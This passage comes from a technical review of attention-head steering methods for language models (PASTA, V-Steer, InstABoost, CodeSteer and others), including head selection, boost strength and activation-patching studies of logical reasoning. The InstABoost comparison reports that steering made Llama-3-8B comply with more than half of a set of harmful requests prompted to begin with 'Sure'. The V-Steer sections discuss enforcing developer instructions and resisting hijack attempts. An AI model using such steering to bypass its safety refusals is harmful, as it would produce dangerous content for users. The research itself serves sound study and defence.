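4. In the selected heads, multiply the value vectors of the developer's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25.
5. Generate the answer from the edited values.

Suppose the model is about to begin its answer with "Je". In one head, the user's instruction adds 1.1 to the logit of "Je" and the developer's instruction subtracts 0.2. V-Steer selects this head because 1.1 is greater than −0.2. After the edit, the user's instruction adds 0.275 and the developer's subtracts 0.7, so together they now lower the logit of "Je".

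The calculation depends on a single token, which may reveal little if both possible answers begin with the same word. It also leaves out what later layers do with a head's output. This doesn't seem to matter much in practice, since a gradient-based measure that includes later layers selected heads that worked about equally well.

V-Steer also needs the locations of the developer's and the user's instructions in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues tried to find them automatically. They sorted one layer's heads into two groups by how similar their attention was at the last prompt token, then took the stretch of text each group attended to most. In this case, attention patterns were a poor guide to which words mattered. Llama-3.1-8B then followed the developer's instruction in 34.2% of cases on one test, compared with 82.9% when V-Steer used the whole system message (the part of the prompt written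 by the developer) and the whole user message.

Once the instructions were located, V-Steer increased how often three models obeyed the developer from 4–18% to 70–92% on Control Illusion, a benchmark of directly contradictory instructions such as "all uppercase" and "all lowercase". Adding a sentence to insist on the developer's instruction never got a model above 32%.

Gains were smaller on IHEval, a broader benchmark whose conflicts can also come from earlier conversation or tool output. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 11.4% to 38.3%, and to 47.6% when the prompt also explained which instructions take priority. Conflicts involving tool output remained almost entirely unsolved.

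### Why V-Steer edits values

Zeng and colleagues edit value vectors in the selected heads, whereas PASTA changes attention weights. They chose value vectors partly because editing them takes no attention away from other tokens. On Control Illusion, PASTA-style reweighting reached 58–79% and did worse than V-Steer in every setting.

The other reason is speed. V-Steer edits the stored values once, after prefill, and the model then generates text with its usual fast attention software. In Zeng and colleagues' implementation, PASTA-style reweighting instead writes out the attention map for every generated token. These are the times for Llama-3.1-8B:

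| Method | Milliseconds per token | Relative to no steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10.3 | 1.00 |
| V-Steer | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Attention reweighting | 24.7 | 2.40 |

AAI should avoid most of this slowdown, even though it does change attention weights, because it intervenes only during prefill.

Editing values makes the selection of heads less precise, because in many recent models several heads share the same keys and values. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, four heads share each set, so if V-Steer selects one of them, the edit changes all four. Attention reweighting can change one head without changing the other three, because each head has its own queries.

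### Heads that already attend to relevant text

An obvious alternative is to pick the heads that already do roughly what we want and strengthen them. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) applies this to obfuscated code, which programmers or malware authors have deliberately made hard to read. One example is a Java function called `binomialCoefficient`. A model can recognise the formula from the name and give the answer, but it has to trace what the code does when the function has a meaningless name and the program contains irrelevant statements.

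The CodeSteer method uses ordinary program analysis to find the relevant statements, which are those that depend on the program's input and affect its output, together with the conditions that control them. It gives every prompt token $j$ a relevance $p_j$. These values sum to one, and most of the total goes to tokens in the relevant statements.

A head's score is the average, over a small set of sample programs, of

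$$g = \sum_j A_j\, p_j$$

where $A_j$ is the head's attention weight on token $j$ when the model generates its first output token. If 50 tokens are equally relevant and the rest are irrelevant, each of the 50 has a relevance of 0.02. A head that gives them 60% of its attention scores 0.012, and one that gives them 10% scores 0.002. CodeSteer keeps roughly the top quarter of heads in each of a group of late layers. It multiplies their attention weights by a factor that grows with each token's relevance, and it does so only while the model generates its answer.

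Choosing heads that already attend to the relevant text suits methods that multiply attention weights, because multiplication adds little attention to text that a head mostly ignores. If a head gives the relevant text 30% of its attention, multiplying those weights by 10 raises the share to 81%, but if it gives the text 1%, the share rises to only 9%. A head that already attends to relevant statements has presumably also learned to extract something useful from them.

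Rong and colleagues asked models true-or-false questions about what programs do. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one set of programs fell from 76.5% to 64.0% after obfuscation, and CodeSteer raised it to 77.4%. DeepSeek-6.7B recovered less on another set, where its accuracy fell from 79.0% to 66.9% and rose to 70.3% with steering. These experiments test CodeSteer as a whole, so they do not show how much the choice of heads contributed.

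CodeSteer did not help when the obfuscation rewrote a single expression, for example `a+b` as `(a^b)+2*(a&b)`. In these cases accuracy was 67.2% without steering and 67.1% with it. The analysis identifies which statements matter, but the model still has to work out what they mean. AAI's masks have a similar limit, since linking Rule14 to its content does not help a model that misreads the rule.

CodeSteer's way of choosing heads would be the easiest of these methods to transfer to AAI. The prompt's solved problems contain later mentions of rules, such as "Rule14" in a line of reasoning. To look directly for heads that connect a rule's name with its content, one could measure how much attention each head gives from these mentions to the content of the rule they name, and keep the heads with the highest values. This takes one pass over the prompt and no labelled answers.

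### Heads that affect the model's uncertainty

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method that gives a language model a claim and two pieces of evidence. The model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral, and then explains why it is unsure. One version uses PASTA's formula to direct attention to passages where the texts agree or conflict.

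To measure uncertainty, Sun and colleagues use the entropy of the model's three probabilities:

$$u = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log P(y)$$

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and highest when all three verdicts are equally likely. The researchers remove one head by setting its output to zero, run the model again, and record how much $u$ rises or falls. They average the size of this change over 300 examples, repeat this for every head, and keep the 100 heads with the largest averages. They do this separately for each model and dataset.

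This approach needs no labelled answers, because entropy does not depend on which verdict is correct. It also takes less compute than PASTA's profiling. It needs about 307,000 runs per dataset for a model with 1,024 heads, but each run only has to produce the probabilities of three verdicts, not a full answer.

Entropy can miss important heads, however. Suppose a model gives "supports" a probability of 0.6, "neutral" 0.3 and "refutes" 0.1. If removing a head swaps the probabilities of "supports" and "refutes", the verdict reverses but the entropy stays at 0.90, so the head would score zero on this example.

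Removing a head also differs from redirecting its attention. For example, a head may matter because it attends to the claim, but be of little use once CLUE makes it attend to the evidence. PASTA avoids this problem by testing each head with the same intervention it later uses.

Steering modestly improved CLUE's explanations. Sun and colleagues measured whether an explanation mentions the words that actually affect the model's uncertainty, using a correlation that ranges from −1 to 1. For Qwen2.5-14B on health claims, the correlation was −0.028 with an ordinary prompt, 0.006 when the prompt listed the relevant passages, and 0.033 with steering added. The correlation rose in all six combinations of model and dataset. But twelve people who ranked a sample of the explanations rated overall quality slightly higher without steering. The researchers suspect that steering ties explanations too closely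 to the selected passages, some of which are only fragments of phrases.

### Selecting tokens instead of heads

The kind of attention pattern that AAI uses to choose heads can also be used to choose tokens. In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) noticed that models sometimes copy irrelevant details from the solved examples in a prompt. In one case, the solved example was about jars that each hold 160 quarters. The new question was about six jars of sprinkles, each enough for eight cupcakes, and the model began by calculating 6 × 160.

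Their method, Few-shot Attention Intervention, looks for tokens that have taken in little information from the text around them. In each layer, it averages the attention maps of all the heads and reads off how much each example token attends to itself. If the token is the $i$-th in its example, the method flags it when

$$\bar{A}_{ii} > \frac{1}{i}$$

The right-hand side is the share of attention the token would give itself if it spread its attention evenly over the example so far. In every head of the layer, the method then stops generated tokens from attending to flagged tokens. It never blocks attention to the first token of the prompt, because many heads use that token as an attention sink.

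With Llama-3-8B, this affected about 16% of the tokens in an example, most often symbols such as "=". Accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, rose from 40.9% to 46.9%, or 15 more correct answers out of 254. On GSM8k, it rose from 70.3% to 71.2%. The much larger Llama-3-70B did not improve on GSM8k.

Yan and colleagues treat a token that attends mostly to itself as a likely distraction, because the model may use it without its context. In AAI's anchor heads, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, self-attention supposedly preserves useful information about the premises. Both could be right, since AAI uses individual heads and Few-shot Attention Intervention uses the average of a whole layer, but strong self-attention clearly does not have one fixed meaning.

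Their threshold also falls as the example gets longer, so it depends less on length than AAI's fixed cut-off of 0.04.

### What AAI saves, and what it gives up

The next table compares what each method needs in order to choose heads. The numbers of runs are for a model with 1,024 heads.

| Method | What it measures in each head | What it needs to know | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAI | Diagonal lines in the attention map | Nothing about the task | One, for each prompt or each model |
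| PASTA | Performance when it steers only that head | Correct answers and highlighted text | About 4.1 million, once per model |
| V-Steer | Contribution of each instruction to the next token | Where both instructions are | One for each prompt |
| CodeSteer | Attention to relevant code | Which statements matter | One for each sample program |
| CLUE | Change in uncertainty without that head | The possible verdicts | About 307,000 for each dataset |

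*Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) ranks heads by the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Steering the top 38% of heads worked best for two small reasoning models on competition mathematics.

AAI needs neither labelled answers nor a separate trial of each head, so it is easy to apply to a new model. However, its criterion is not directly connected to the task. AAI measures the same diagonals whether the prompt contains logic puzzles or recipes, and it would select the same heads if the masks linked each rule's number to the wrong content. V-Steer needs equally few runs of the model, but its choice of heads depends on the content of the prompt and the answer the model is about to give.

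The published gains cannot show which criterion is best, because the methods differ in almost everything else, including the task, the models, and how much the highlighted text reveals about the answer. A fair comparison would keep AAI's masks and puzzles and change only how the heads are chosen.

PASTA's profiling would be hard to use in that comparison. Testing each of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads on 200 puzzles would take 230,400 full solutions, which is feasible, but the results would mostly be noise. AAI changes accuracy by about one point when it reweights a hundred heads or more, so a single head's effect would be far too small to detect with 200 right-or-wrong answers.

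A finer measure than the number of correct answers would help. Researchers could take a correct solution and record the probability the model gives to the right rule number at each step. Even a small shift would be measurable, and one pass over the solution would cover every step. Nguyen and colleagues already measured such probabilities in their later work on reasoning circuits, so they have most of what they would need to rank heads this way.

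## Is it better to reweight a few heads or all of them?

Steering a few well-chosen heads can produce almost the whole effect, and leaving the rest alone usually avoids some damage. Steering every head can also work well if the boost is mild. All-heads steering fails most clearly in PASTA, which multiplies attention to the highlighted text a hundredfold, and succeeds most clearly in InstABoost, which multiplies it by at most twenty. The difference in boost strength probably explains much of the disagreement, but few of the experiments separate its effect from that of the number of heads.

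### PASTA with every head

Zhang and colleagues steered all 1,024 heads of LLaMA-7B at once on their JSON task, then one layer at a time, then one head at a time. Steering all the heads at once gave worse results than no steering. Results for single layers and single heads varied widely. Steering the heads selected by PASTA's profiling worked much better than any of these. With 53 of those heads, the rate of valid JSON rose from 60.0% to 96.6%, and the rate of correct occupations rose from 54.9% to 85.1%.

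They think steering every head makes the model attend too much to the highlighted text and too little to everything else it needs. The JSON task is very sensitive to this because the user highlights only the instruction, while the occupation is in the biography. If the model attends to little besides the instruction, it can produce the right format but can't fill in the occupation.

As the researchers steered more heads, LLaMA-7B followed the instruction more closely, but beyond some point it gradually gave fewer correct occupations and wrote less fluently on the pronoun task. They recommend steering 50 to 150 of the model's heads, or 5–15%.

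These results all used the same hundredfold boost. Zhang and colleagues report that PASTA is fairly insensitive to the size of the boost, but that finding concerns the heads PASTA selects. A boost that is harmless when applied to 53 heads could be far too strong when applied to 1,024.

### V-Steer's selected heads and the rest

In V-Steer, steering all heads did no such harm. Zeng and colleagues applied the same edit to different sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how often it obeyed the developer instead of the user. The table averages their results over four versions of the prompt:

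| Heads steered | Obeyed the developer | Collapsed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – |
| Selected by V-Steer | 82.0% | 0.02% |
| All | 83.0% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 61.6% | 0.35% |
| Only those V-Steer did not select | 9.8% | 0.38% |

An output counts as collapsed if its most frequent run of five words repeats more than twice.

Steering all heads was more accurate than steering only the selected ones in every version of the prompt, by 0.4 to 1.4 points, but it also made collapse about 14 times as common. Zeng and colleagues consider this increase in collapse a good reason to select heads, and the last row of the table supports them. Steering the unselected heads barely affected obedience but produced the most collapse, so including them seems to add collapse with very little benefit.

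The drawback is small, however. Per 10,000 answers, steering all heads would give about 100 more obedient answers and 27 more collapsed ones. Someone who cared only about obedience might reasonably steer all heads. But a test for repetition misses subtler damage, such as an answer that follows the format but contains factual errors.

The choice of heads matters even when the set is large. Steering a random half of the heads achieved about 70% of the gain from steering all of them, presumably because that half contained about half of the useful heads. It also caused more collapse than steering the selected heads did.

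Steering every head did much less harm with V-Steer than with PASTA, possibly because V-Steer edits value vectors and so takes no attention away from the question the model has to answer.

V-Steer may also edit a large fraction of the heads, because selecting one head changes all four that share its values. If each head independently had a 20% chance of being selected, V-Steer would edit about 59% of them.

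Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with true attention reweighting. They applied PASTA's formula either to V-Steer's selected heads or to all heads, and tuned the strength of each version separately, which is fairer than using one strength for both. In their discussion, they focus on V-Steer's lead over attention reweighting and do not say whether the selected heads did better than the full set.

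### Thirty heads and conflicts between text and image

*Beyond Modality Preference* has the most complete set of comparisons for attention reweighting. It studies models that receive a picture and a text that disagree. In one example, the picture shows a person running, while the text says the person is standing still. When asked what the person is doing, the model has to follow one or the other. Across 2,000 such questions, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the picture's answer 47% of the time and the text's answer 42%.

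The researchers looked for heads that influence this choice:

1. Give the model the conflicting picture and text, and measure how much more probable it finds the picture's answer than the text's answer.
2. Give it the picture alone, and save each head's output at the last token of the prompt. Do the same with the text alone.
3. Return to the conflicting input and replace one head's output with the one saved from the picture alone. Measure how far the model's preference moves toward the picture's answer.
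4. Repeat step 3 with the output saved from the text alone, and measure the movement toward the text's answer.
5. Score the head by the smaller of the two movements, counting any movement in the wrong direction as zero.

They averaged the scores over ten examples and kept the top 30 of more than 1,000 heads. To steer toward the picture, they added a number to the attention scores of the picture's tokens in these heads and subtracted it from the scores of the text's tokens. The number is 30 for the top-scoring head and proportionally lower for the others.

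They then compared these heads with several alternatives:

| Heads steered | Picture's answer, when steering toward the picture | Text's answer, when steering toward the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.25% | 42.20% |
| 30 random heads | 47.50% | 44.55% |
| 30 random heads from the same layers as the top 30 | 54.75% | 50.55% |
| 30 lowest-scoring heads | 47.20% | 42.40% |
| 30 highest-scoring heads | 79.50% | 86.75% |
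| All heads | 77.10% | 86.70% |

Reweighting random heads had almost no effect. Reweighting random heads from the right layers produced about a fifth of the gain, so the layer matters, but most of the effect depends on the particular heads. This is good evidence that reweighting a small set of heads can produce nearly all of the gain.

There is weaker evidence that steering all heads is worse than steering the top 30. When the model was steered toward the text, the two versions differed by one correct answer out of 2,000. When it was steered toward the picture, the top-30 version got 48 more answers right. That gap is statistically significant unless there were more than about 600 questions that only one version got right, so it is probably real.

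The paper also does not specify whether the all-heads version still scaled each head's steering strength by its score, but two of the results suggest that it did.

Adding 30 to an attention score multiplies its weight by $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, before renormalising. Boosting the picture that much in every head would leave almost no attention for the question. The model could hardly have given the picture's answer 77% of the time without using the question.

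Second, when the researchers steered the lowest-scoring heads, the model gave the picture's answer 47.20% of the time whether they steered toward the picture or the text. One would expect this if these heads had scores of zero and so received no boost.

If this reading is right, the all-heads version steered influential heads strongly and most others weakly. Its success then suggests that a gradual reduction in strength can replace a strict cut-off between selected and unselected heads, but it is little evidence about whether giving every head the same strong boost would work.

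The test would also have missed damage such as the repetition that Zeng and colleagues measured, because the model's answers averaged about three tokens, which is too short for repetition to show.

### InstABoost's theory of competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues make the main case for steering every head. Their method, InstABoost, adds one constant, $B$, to the attention scores of all instruction tokens in every head and layer. It needs no profiling, and $B$ is its only setting.

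Their argument builds on Logicbreaks, an earlier framework that treats a transformer layer as applying if-then rules. At every step, the layer attends to the rules whose conditions hold and adds their conclusions to a list of facts. Some rules come from the instruction and others from the rest of the prompt. When the model fails to follow an instruction, rules from the rest of the prompt have outweighed the instruction's rules.

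Suppose that $m$ instruction rules and $k$ other rules apply. Without steering, each gets a weight of $1/(m+k)$. Adding $B$ to the scores of the instruction rules changes the weights to

$$\text{instruction rule: } \frac{e^B}{m e^B + k} \qquad\qquad \text{other rule: } \frac{1}{m e^B + k}$$

With two instruction rules, eight others and a tenfold boost, each instruction rule goes from 0.10 to 0.36 and each other rule from 0.10 to 0.036. To override the instruction in the same way as before, the rest of the prompt would have to push about 2.8 times as hard. In general, this factor is

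$$\frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}$$

Useful information in the rest of the prompt becomes weaker by the same factor. The theory therefore predicts over-focus when $B$ is too large, meaning the model follows the instruction but ignores details it needs to answer. Each fact in the framework is either on or off, so a weakened rule can stop working altogether once its contribution falls below a threshold.

Guardieiro and colleagues checked these predictions on a small model trained to apply logical rules. They added text designed to make the model forget a fact or ignore a rule, and repeated it until the model failed. With a larger $B$, the model failed only after more repetitions. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell only slightly, from 99.6% with no boost to 99.3% with $B = 2.5$, about a twelvefold boost.

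The theory explains why boosting an instruction helps and why too much boosting hurts. It does not show that selecting heads is unnecessary, because it represents a layer's attention as a single operation, with no specialised heads to select. The researchers argue separately that selection is unnecessary because a small constant boost changes little in a head that gives the instruction almost no attention.

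### InstABoost against PASTA and SpotLight

Guardieiro and colleagues tested the methods on 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B. The tasks ask the model to express an emotion, adopt a power-seeking or wealth-seeking persona, comply with harmful requests, answer questions correctly, or avoid toxic language. The table gives average success rates in percent:

| Type of task | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
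|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (6 tasks) | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Persona (4) | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Harmful requests (2) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |
| Question answering (2) | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Toxicity (1) | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

InstABoost beat PASTA on 13 tasks and tied on the other two. Four of the wins were by only two points, but the gap was much larger on harmful requests, where the instruction told the model to begin with "Sure" and to answer even if the answer could be harmful. The model complied with more than half of these requests under InstABoost and none under PASTA.

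These results show that steering all heads can work well, but they don't cleanly test whether it beats steering selected heads. The researchers tuned InstABoost's boost for each task, choosing a factor between 1 and 20, but kept PASTA's fixed at 100. PASTA may therefore have lost because its boost was too strong or untuned.

PASTA may also have steered more heads than Zhang and colleagues recommend. Guardieiro and colleagues selected the heads that ranked in the top 700 of 1,024 for every task they profiled. With four tasks, as in the original PASTA experiments, about 220 heads would meet that criterion by chance.

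SpotLight's results are a further reason not to attribute InstABoost's success on these tasks just to the number of heads it steers. SpotLight also steers every head, but it almost never produced harmful answers, and it did worse than the instruction alone on personas.

On the emotion tasks, PASTA's hundredfold boost to selected heads did not make the text less fluent. Its answers averaged 1.81 out of 2 for fluency, compared with 1.76 for the instruction alone, 1.74 for InstABoost and 1.42 for SpotLight.

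### What a boost does to heads that ignore the target

The effect of a boost depends on how much attention a head already gives to the target text. If a head gives it a share $w$ and the boost multiplies its weights by $b$, the new share is

$$\frac{b\,w}{1 + (b - 1)\,w}$$

SpotLight's boost varies with $w$. For a target share $t$, a head below the target ends up with a share of $t/(1 + t - w)$. The next table compares a tenfold boost, which is within InstABoost's range, with PASTA's hundredfold boost and with SpotLight at a target of 30%:

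| Share before | Tenfold boost | Hundredfold boost | SpotLight, target 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 23% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 23% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 25% |
| 30% | 81% | 98% | 30% |

In the JSON task, a head that mainly attends to the biography might give the instruction 1% of its attention. Boosting the instruction tenfold leaves 91% of the head's attention on the rest of the prompt, so the head can keep doing roughly what it did before. A hundredfold boost leaves only half of its attention there.

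A mild boost therefore greatly changes heads that already attend to the instruction and leaves the others mostly unchanged. A hundredfold boost is much less selective, so choosing the heads in advance becomes important. This would explain why PASTA needs head selection and InstABoost apparently does not.

Unlike a mild boost, SpotLight applies the largest multiplier to the heads that pay least attention to the instruction, which brings all heads below the target to nearly the same share. Heads that specialise in reading the question then pay about a quarter less attention to it. This calculation supports Guardieiro and colleagues, who attribute answers that ignore the question to SpotLight's variable boost. When asked to define art in a sad tone, the model still answered the question with InstABoost at a nineteenfold boost, although less fluently than at a threefold one.

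The strength of the boost also matters for total attention across the model. If 5% of each head's attention in LLaMA-7B goes to the instruction, boosting 53 heads a hundredfold raises their share to 84%, but raises the average over all 1,024 heads to only 9%. Boosting every head 1.9-fold would produce the same average, and boosting every head a hundredfold would raise it to 84%.

When PASTA compares reweighting selected heads with reweighting all heads, it therefore also compares a small shift in attention with a very large one. Real heads differ in how much they attend to the instruction, so the exact numbers would differ, but the shift would still be much larger with all heads.

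### Which comparisons control for strength?

| Comparison | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA: selected heads or all | The same hundredfold boost | All heads did worse than no steering |
| V-Steer: selected heads or all | The same edit to the values | All heads obeyed slightly more often but collapsed more |
| PASTA's formula on V-Steer's heads or on all heads | Tuned for each | Both did worse than V-Steer |
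| Text and image: 30 heads or all | The same maximum, probably reduced for less influential heads | 30 heads did slightly better toward the picture and equally well toward the text |
| InstABoost or PASTA | InstABoost tuned up to twentyfold, PASTA fixed at a hundredfold | InstABoost did better on 13 of 15 tasks |

Using the same boost for a few heads and for all heads puts the larger set at a disadvantage if the boost was chosen to suit the smaller one. Tuning the boost separately for each set shows which approach works best in practice. To learn whether selecting heads reduces side effects, researchers could tune both versions so that the model follows the instruction equally often, then compare how much useful context is lost with each.

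Zeng and colleagues show that the strength of reweighting can matter a lot even when the method of choosing heads stays the same. They tested the version of V-Steer that uses the whole system and user messages on MMLU, where there is no conflict to resolve. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 66.1% to 57.6% at the default strength, which multiplies the user's values by 0.25, but only to 64.2% when they multiplied those values by 0.75. The weaker setting still raised obedience to the developer from 6.8% to 60.6%, compared with 82.9% at the default strength.

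They also found that very strong steering can look successful when it has made the model's output incoherent. Some attempts to hijack the model failed for this reason, and the benchmark counted those failures as successful resistance. A comparison between reweighting a few heads and reweighting many could be misleading in the same way if it counted only successes.

Differences in models and prompts, as well as in strength, could explain the conflict between PASTA and InstABoost. Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on LLaMA-7B without training it to follow instructions, and gave it long biographies that contained the answer. Guardieiro and colleagues tested InstABoost on a newer model that already followed most of the instructions fairly well, and many of their prompts were short questions. Over-focus should do more harm when the model needs a lot of information from text the user did not highlight.

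An easy and direct test would be to repeat PASTA's JSON experiment on all heads with boosts of 2, 5, 10 and 100. If the strength of the boost is the main problem, the smaller boosts should beat the unsteered model's 60% valid JSON without reducing the number of correct occupations. If even a twofold boost in every head made results worse, the case for selecting heads would be much stronger.

The number of query tokens reweighted also affects how much attention moves. PASTA and InstABoost reweight the row of every query token, but AAI changes only the rows that involve rule identifiers. This may help explain why reweighting every head with AAI improved the largest models, even though AAI blocks other rules completely.

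### Steering head outputs instead of attention

Methods that add a vector to a head's output give further evidence that the choice of heads matters. *COMPASS* by Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (unrelated to the method of the same name for reducing made-up facts) steers heads this way to improve mathematical reasoning.

COMPASS first has a model answer mathematics problems without explaining its work. For each head, it averages the output at the end of the prompt over the problems the model gets right, then subtracts the average over those the model gets wrong. The difference is a direction associated with correct answers. COMPASS then estimates how much pushing each head's output in this direction would favour first words that tend to precede correct answers. It steers only the heads with the highest estimates.

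In one problem, half of 30 sheep give 1 kg of milk a day and the other half give 2 kg. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B gave the total as 15 kg. With steering, it began with "To find the total milk collected", worked through the two halves and reached the correct answer, 45 kg. Steering raised accuracy on GSM8k by an average of 16 points across three models.

Reweighting the wrong heads sometimes lowered accuracy, and reweighting random heads gave no reliable benefit. When the researchers used Li and colleagues' method, which picks the heads whose outputs best distinguish right from wrong answers, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 500 harder problems fell from 40.8% to 23.6%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 53.8% to 30.6%. A head's output can contain information about whether an answer will be correct without usefully influencing that answer.

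But the best number of heads isn't always small. CREST, the probe-based method from *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, worked best with the top 38% of heads, while COMPASS reportedly gets much of its effect from very few. The two methods steer in different directions and target different behaviour, so neither number is a good guide for the other method, let alone for attention reweighting.

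Choosing the right heads probably matters more for these methods, which add a vector to a head's output, than for a mild attention boost. A mild boost has little effect on a head that ignores the target text. COMPASS adjusts the size of its vector to the normal variation in each head's output, so it would noticeably change any head it steered, including heads irrelevant to the task. Those heads therefore have to be excluded when choosing which ones to steer.

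## Does an attention pattern show what a head does?

An attention pattern is weak evidence of what a head does. It shows which tokens the head attends to, but not what information the head takes from them or whether later layers use the result. To find out, researchers have to change the head's activity and see how the model's output changes. The AAI researchers did this in later work on logic problems and found small groups of heads that the models rely on heavily. They did not check whether these were copy, anchor or aggregation heads.

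### What a map leaves out

A token's contribution through a head depends on both its attention weight and its value vector, but an attention map shows only the weights. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token of the prompt and 10% to "round". At full attention, the first token's value vector would add 0.1 to the logit of "Rule14", and that of "round" would add 5. The actual contributions are then 0.09 and 0.5, so "round" supplies about 85% of the effect.

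*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) makes the same distinction and tests it directly. The researchers hold a head's attention weights fixed and shuffle the value vectors among the positions, which changes the head's output but not its attention map.

*A Implies B* (2024), an early study of how language models solve logic problems, describes a real head with this property. One problem gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", along with the truth values of A, B and D, and asks for the truth value of C. In the model Gemma-2-9B, head 6 of layer 23 attends mainly to the variable in the question. When the researchers changed the question from C to E, the change in the answer depended heavily on the head's value vectors and hardly at all on its attention pattern. Earlier heads had already stored information about the relevant rule at the position of that variable, and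 this head passed it on, so its attention map would look much the same whichever rule the model needed.

Later layers may also make no use of a head's output. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) gives an example from a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer concentrated their attention equally strongly, but removing one had a large effect and removing the other had almost none.

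*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews two studies that raised this problem in 2019. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often changed little. These results led researchers to distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes. AAI's role descriptions are plausible, and attention maps are a reasonable place to look for hypotheses, but this doesn't establish that the descriptions are faithful.

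### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal activity in one run with the same part from another run. It needs two prompts that differ in one relevant detail. Nguyen and colleagues used pairs like this one, in which letters stand for statements:

- In the clean prompt, Rule3 is "If L then N". The model knows L and should select Rule3.
- In the corrupted prompt, "If L then N" is Rule2 and Rule3 has a different condition. The model should now select Rule2.

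The researchers measure the logit of "3" minus the logit of "2", written $\Delta$. It should be high for the clean prompt and low for the corrupted one. They then run the corrupted prompt again, but give one head the output it had in the clean run. The head's sufficiency is the share of the gap that this closes:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

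If $\Delta$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1.6 after patching, the sufficiency is 2.4/8, or 0.30. A score of 0 means patching the head restored none of the clean preference, and a score of 1 means it restored all of it.

To test necessity, the researchers reverse the experiment by putting the head's corrupted output into the clean run and measuring how much of the clean preference remains. A low score means the head was necessary. The two measures can disagree, because a head may be able to restore the right choice even though other heads can make up for its loss.

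### The heads behind three decisions

Nguyen and colleagues applied this method to the three points where models are least certain in each reasoning step. Each decision had its own kind of prompt pair:

| Decision | Example of a change to the prompt | Effect on the correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which premise to use | The fact "Q is true" becomes "K is true" | K instead of Q |
| Whether to add another premise | "If B then E" loses its condition B, and another rule becomes "If B, R then E" | Add R after B instead of stopping |
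| Which rule to apply | "If L then N" moves from Rule3 to Rule2 | Rule2 instead of Rule3 |

To find the heads that make a decision, the researchers patched each head at the token just before the decision. They also patched each head at the changed text to find the heads that read the relevant information. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and several Qwen3 models.

For each decision, the researchers restored most of the clean behaviour by patching about 3% of the heads together into the corrupted run. Corrupting the same heads in the clean run removed most of that behaviour. Heads that match known premises with a rule's conditions were mostly in the middle layers, before the heads that select premises and rules.

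The reading heads, which are in earlier layers and whose work is spread across more heads, often served several functions. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, head 12 of layer 11 helped read facts, rules and the conditions of rules. A single label such as "copy" or "anchor" would describe such a head poorly, even if its attention map had a clear shape.

The most important heads stayed fairly stable when the wording changed. The researchers rewrote the solutions two ways in ordinary sentences, such as "apply Rule2, we get 'U'", and ranked the heads again. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least three of the top five heads for each role stayed the same. For the heads that select premises and rules, the overlap mostly stayed between 80% and 100%, even among the top 27. Both versions kept the same sequence of steps, so a freer style of reasoning might use other heads.

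### Removing the heads

The patching experiments used artificial problems with letters. To see whether the same heads mattered elsewhere, Nguyen and colleagues switched them off while models solved ProofWriter and ProntoQA problems. For each decision, they switched off the top five reading heads and the top five decision heads, or eight of each in Phi-4. That is about 1% of a model's heads per decision and 3% for all three decisions.

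Each cell gives percent accuracy on ProofWriter, then ProntoQA. The scores for intact models come from the researchers' earlier experiments with the same prompt format.

| Model | Intact | Without rule-selection heads | Without premise-selection heads | Without heads for adding premises | Without all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7 / 89.0 | 33.2 / 0.4 | 51.5 / 36.6 | 38.7 / 23.0 | 33.3 / 0.0 |
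| Qwen3-4B | – | 35.5 / 27.8 | 57.7 / 48.6 | 47.7 / 43.8 | 33.3 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.7 / 97.2 | 41.2 / 10.6 | 52.3 / 37.0 | 46.3 / 45.0 | 34.2 / 0.4 |
| Phi-4 | 76.3 / 99.4 | 47.5 / 26.2 | 55.8 / 28.6 | 65.2 / 67.4 | 41.0 / 35.0 |

Random guessing would score about 33% on ProofWriter, which has three possible answers, and 50% on ProntoQA, which has two. Scores near zero on ProntoQA mean a model often gave no usable answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, kept repeating itself until it reached the length limit.

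By contrast, removing a random 3% of heads had little effect on average over three draws. This is strong evidence that the selected heads matter, particularly since the researchers had found them on different problems. But the random heads could come from any layer, so some of the difference may be due to which layers the heads were in.

The scores are less informative about how the groups compare. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that accuracy cannot show further damage once it reaches a floor. Llama-3.1-8B already scored at chance on ProofWriter without its rule-selection heads, so also removing the other two groups could hardly lower its accuracy.

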